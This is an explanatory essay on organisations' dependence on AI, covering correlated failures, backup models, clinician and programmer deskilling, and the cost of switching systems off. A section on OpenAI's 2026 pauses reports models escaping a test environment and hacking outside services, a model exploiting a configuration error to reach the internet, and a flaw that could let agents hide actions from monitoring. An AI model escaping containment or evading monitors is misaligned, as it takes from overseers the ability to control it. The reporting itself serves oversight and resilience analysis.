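*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a November 2026 report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, distinguishes *concentration risk*, in which many organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, from *correlation risk*, in which separate systems fail in similar ways without sharing a supplier. University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across entire industries. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that correlation is harder to notice because the connection can't be seen in any single breakdown. It may become visible only when unrelated companies face similar complaints and lawsuits.

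This matters to insurers because they rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a once-in-a-thousand-years bill is about $21 million. If a tenth of each company's risk comes from one event that hits them all, the average stays the same, but the once-in-a-thousand-years bill is $1 billion.

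The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that it does not measure how often systemic failures occur or what they cost. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that Zurich commissioned the study, and summarises the study's view of diversification as a false sense of security. That view seems too strong for outages. Even if a tenth of failures have a shared cause, a second supplier cuts the time without service by almost 90%. The warning is more convincing for wrong answers, where the comparisons between models support it.

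Many companies would struggle to tell which case they are in. In an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, 91% said they did not fully understand their organisation's dependencies on AI suppliers, models and infrastructure, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Although 73% said their AI systems were intentionally multi-vendor, 69% said the variety came partly from separate decisions by business units. If the marketing department uses one model and the finance department another, the company has two suppliers but neither department has a backup. IBM sells AI services, so it benefits from such worries, but the distinction between a second supplier and a backup is still useful.

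### Choosing a model that fails differently

A company can measure how different two models are by running both on its own past tasks and counting the errors they share. Suppose its main model gets 50 of 1,000 tasks wrong, and it is considering two others:

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it gets wrong | 40 | 60 |
| Tasks that it and the main model both get wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Main model's errors that it gets right | 20 | 40 |
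| Its errors on tasks the main model gets right | 10 | 50 |

Model B is the better standby for an outage because it makes fewer mistakes when working alone, but Model C is the better checker. If staff look into every disagreement, Model C can reveal 40 of the main model's 50 errors, compared with 20 for Model B. However, staff would have at least 90 disagreements to investigate instead of 30. A company that wants the best standby and the best checker may therefore have to pay for both models.

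Counts of shared errors are imprecise. If one test produces ten, a repeat with similar tasks could easily produce five or fifteen. TeckNexus' *Model Redundancy Doesn't Mean Safety* recommends asking suppliers about their models' origins and testing with cases that models of that kind often get wrong. Difficult cases give more errors to compare, though they overstate how often the models will fail in everyday work. The company must also repeat the test when a supplier updates its model, since two models that differed last year may since have been trained on the same material.

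### Simpler methods and practice

A backup that doesn't use a language model is less likely than a second model to repeat the first model's mistakes. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, suggests falling back on keyword search when AI search fails, which gives worse results but still lets people find documents. TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk*, written by an executive at a company that sells risk-management software, recommends fixed rules or manual work as backups and warns that a business with only AI options may have a single point of failure.

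Fixed rules suit tasks with clear limits. An insurer whose AI model approves small claims could use a rule that pays claims under $500 with complete paperwork and holds the rest. During an outage, the insurer can still pay the simplest claims. While the AI is working, the insurer can also use the rule as a check, by sending every approval that breaks it to a person. The rule can't interpret an unusual letter, and a fault in the claims database would affect both the rule and the AI, since they use the same records. But a misconception that the AI picked up from the web won't affect the rule.

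Allianz Commercial, another insurer, has a category called *AI-dependency loss* for losses that grow because such a fallback is missing. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes these as cases where something other than AI causes an interruption, but the company's reliance on AI makes it longer or more expensive.

A company needs to practise switching to its backup, whatever that is, because the account may have expired or its usage limit may be too low for a full day's work. It can find such problems by sending 5% of its live work through the backup every day and all of it for an hour each month. It should also practise undoing the AI's decisions, because a wrong answer, unlike an outage, may already have moved money. Levi's *Разные ИИ-сервисы могут совершать одинаковые ошибки* lists whether the company can undo those decisions among the questions in the Zurich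 report, along with whether it can replace the service or switch it off without halting essential work. Even regular practice can't show how the backup will perform when thousands of other customers move to it in the same hour.

### When a second supplier makes things worse

Thoughtworks is less enthusiastic about automatic switching between models, because it adds complexity and requires continual testing with every model the system might use. The switching software can also cause problems, as it did at GitHub.

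Suppose the software that switches between the two services breaks down 0.2% of the time, making both unreachable. If each service is down 1% of the time and a tenth of failures are shared, adding the second service still cuts the company's total downtime from 1% to about 0.31%. But if each service is down only 0.3% of the time, adding the second cuts the total only to about 0.23%. That saves about six hours a year, which may not justify the testing and the second contract. The company could instead have staff switch by hand, which would be slower but would let it use simpler software with fewer ways to fail.

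Thoughtworks also suggests using the same model through a different hosting company. The prompts need little adjustment and staff already know how the model behaves, so this may be the cheapest protection against an outage at one host. It doesn't protect against wrong answers, because both copies will give them, or against the model becoming unavailable everywhere, as Fable 5 did.

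## Doctors and AI developers who had to work without their AI

When no AI model is available, an institution's own staff usually become its *fallback*, meaning whatever does the work when the key agent can't. But people who did a job well before the AI arrived may no longer be able to. It was possible to check this at four Polish clinics because, after introducing an AI system, they switched it off on some days.

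### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, whether an examination used AI depended on its date. The researchers compared only examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

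These doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. That is a fall of six percentage points, or about one patient in 17, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

With the AI on, the detection rate was 25.3%. A manager comparing days with and without the AI in early 2022 would have credited it with an improvement of 2.9 percentage points, although the rate had been higher, at 28.4%, before the doctors had the AI. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. But if the fall in unaided detection was real, a replacement gap had opened between the AI and the doctors because the doctors got worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may also exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors who work without it in those trials use it on other days.

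### Other explanations for the fall

Dates decided who got AI after its introduction, but nothing random separated the months before from the months after. Several other things changed between the two periods:

- **Workload.** Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.
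- **Patients.** The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.
- **Luck.** The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. An unusually good three months would tend to precede a worse three months anyway.

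The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so it is also unclear how much harm the missed growths would have done. In a reply to letters about their study, three of the researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

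| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This is less reassuring than it looks. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

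A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors has similar strengths and weaknesses. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team suggests that the better doctors may have learned something from using AI, but also urges caution. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

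The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Doctors used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when no box appears, and recover the habit once they know none is coming. Three months is also a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A temporary lapse would matter a lot if a hospital lost its AI for a morning, but little if it lost the AI for a year, because the doctors would have time to recover the habit.

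### Beginners who learn with AI

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill that the Polish doctors had. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 software engineers. The engineers wrote two short programs using Trio, an unfamiliar add-on to the Python language that helps a program do several things at once. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

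Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Anyone supervising an AI programmer needs that skill, even if the AI never goes offline.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers relied on it to write or repair their code and averaged below 40%. Another twelve asked it to explain things and averaged at least 65%, about the same as people without AI. The engineers chose their own approach, though, so the more able ones may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

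Studies outside the workplace have found similar effects. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite student competitions. Those competitions ban AI, so they would tend to exclude people who had let it do their practice for them.

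None of this proves that AI is reducing skill across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to determine because experiments can measure what people learn but only in small groups, while records of AI use cover many more people but don't show what they can do without AI.

### How replacement time grows

An institution can lose its fallback through ordinary staff turnover even if nobody forgets anything, as happened at the clinic that moved its records from paper to computers. Suppose 20 people in an office can process insurance claims by hand when an AI system takes over. Each year a tenth of those still left from the original 20 leave, and their replacements learn only to work with the AI. About ten of the original staff are left after seven years, five after 13 and two or three after 20.

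If the AI then becomes unavailable, the office has to rebuild the skill. Suppose each person who has it can teach one colleague in six months, and that colleague can then teach others:

months to rebuild = 6 × log₂(20 ÷ number of people who still have the skill)

This gives a delay of about six months after seven years, a year after 13 and a year and a half after 20. The office could shorten the delay by hiring from outside, unless its competitors had also introduced the system and lost the skill.

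### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own models. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used Codex, its programming agent. In a survey Anthropic published that December, its engineers and researchers estimated they used Claude in about 60% of their work, though more than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it. These are the companies' own figures, and both have probably risen since. A pause in using the models at such a company might therefore show how well it can work without them.

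OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped from a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also attributes the pause to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

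OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which is too vague to compare with the harm the pause may have prevented.

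This was a poor test of dependence. OpenAI delayed new models, but apparently did not take existing ones away from its staff or customers.

The second pause came closer to making developers work without their AI. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its most capable models and "internal inference", which means running them inside the company. Both resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had barred internet access by then.

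Even so, OpenAI used AI to test whether its defences were good enough. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. This was probably a sensible use of agents, since they were the attackers OpenAI feared, but it meant that the company relied on AI to establish when it was safe to start using its AI again.

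METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, provided a partial check by reporting weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

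The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work for one or two weeks. They are much weaker evidence of how productive its staff would be without any models, or of whether it could stop for six months. The company could also choose what to exempt and when to resume, unlike under the government order that took Fable 5 away from its users.

### What dependence does to the off switch

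An institution may keep the technical and legal power to switch off an AI system but find that using it costs too much. Stopping is worthwhile if:

expected harm avoided > cost of stopping

Suppose an AI system shows signs of a dangerous fault, and leaving it on carries a 10% chance of causing 200 units of harm. Stopping it avoids an expected 20 units of harm. If trained staff can take over, stopping causes 10 units of harm, so the institution is better off by 10 if it stops the system. If nobody can take over, stopping causes 40 units of harm, so the institution is better off by 20 if it leaves the system on, even though the fault is just as dangerous.

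Dependence therefore raises the amount of evidence an institution needs before it will act. An institution with a fallback should stop the system when the chance of harm exceeds 5% (10 ÷ 200), but one without a fallback should wait until the chance exceeds 20%. Between those levels, an institution without a fallback has to keep using the system despite warnings that would otherwise justify stopping it, and hope they are wrong.

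With the same numbers, a fallback reduces an institution's expected loss by 10 at each warning of this kind, because the institution can stop at a loss of 10 instead of accepting an expected harm of 20. If upkeep is 2 a year, the fallback is worth maintaining when such warnings come more than once every five years, even without counting its use in ordinary outages.

Switching off an AI system can do great harm even when nothing has gone wrong. If the system saves many lives, a hospital should need good evidence before switching it off. Of the loss of 40, 10 may arise because the AI is better than well-practised staff, and 30 because the staff are out of practice. The 10 reflects a real benefit of the AI, while the hospital could have avoided the 30.

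Competition also makes it harder for AI developers to pause. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It argued that if one developer stopped to improve safety, others might carry on without doing so. Trained staff can't remove this difficulty, but an agreement among rivals to stop together could reduce it, if each could check that the others had complied.

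### Kulveit and colleagues on the gradual loss of influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control over their societies even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. An employer needs workers, who can resign, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to do what people want.

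Each step could look sensible, because a company that replaces its staff with AI beats one that doesn't, and a government that resists the change falls behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the effects to reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws could further reduce people's share of the economy. By the time people wanted to reverse course, they might depend on AI for food, income and security, so stopping would harm them more than they could bear.

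A good reply is that people don't have to be useful to keep their influence. Pensioners vote, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. If AI systems reliably do what their owners and users want, people could own them, tax them and use them to spot a harmful trend earlier than anyone can today. On this view, the dangers are AI systems that don't follow instructions, or a few people owning all the systems that do, and gradual replacement is not a separate problem.

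This reply is persuasive for countries where many people own property and courts enforce their rights. It doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, because those rights have survived partly because people could strike, protest or refuse orders. States that live off oil and need little tax from their citizens often give them little say in government, which suggests that being needed does matter. Some of these states do treat their citizens generously, though, and no country has yet run mainly on AI. Kulveit and colleagues' forecast remains plausible, but studies of 19 doctors or 52 programmers can't show whether it is right.

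### Practice without AI

The usual recommendation for preserving skills is regular work without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend this in a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title. They argue that doctors who trust AI to spot growths may be giving more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduling periods with the AI off, in real work or simulation, and keeping separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

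The Polish study casts doubt on the first suggestion, scheduled practice without AI. After the AI was introduced, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than any practice schedule is likely to require, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, practice without it is not enough to protect their skills. Doctors may also need feedback, for instance from a colleague who checks recordings for growths they missed.

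Practicing without AI on real patients, unlike practicing in simulation, can also lead doctors to miss polyps. In Norway, AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate by 7.6 percentage points. If they switched it off for one examination in ten, they would find polyps in about eight fewer patients per 1,000. The experienced Norwegian doctors, whom the AI did not measurably help, would miss almost no additional polyps.

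Separate records are useful, but detecting a decline takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital needs roughly 820 unaided examinations before it adopts the AI and another 820 afterwards. It could measure such a fall for a department, but rarely for one doctor.

Some of the best evidence on practice comes from aviation, because pilots have flown with extensive automation for decades. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The researchers did not assign pilots to their routes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

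*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that some skills held up better than others. The pilots could mostly still scan instruments and control the aircraft, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The sample is small, but the results suggest that practice should include the decisions that automation normally makes as well as the physical task.

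An institution also needs enough skilled people to do the work during an AI outage. If AI lets six employees do work that once took 20, they can handle only about 30% of the normal load without it. Keeping the other 14 would cancel most of the savings. It is cheaper to decide in advance which work can't wait and check that it fits within that 30%. If it doesn't, the institution can train people in other departments to help, as long as the same outage won't keep them busy too.

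An institution can test the whole arrangement by switching the AI off as a rehearsal, measuring how much work gets done, and looking for tasks that nobody knew depended on it. The rehearsal has to last long enough to cause difficulty. If staff can put off hard cases for two days, a one-day shutdown will look like a success regardless of how skilled they are.

A useful rehearsal for an AI developer would take away the models that write code and check security as well as those in training. Staff could record which tasks stopped and how long the rest took, so the company would know how much stopping these models disrupts its work before it next has to decide whether a danger justifies doing so. The company would need to keep essential monitoring running, or have people ready to do it, because its AI systems would still be serving customers.
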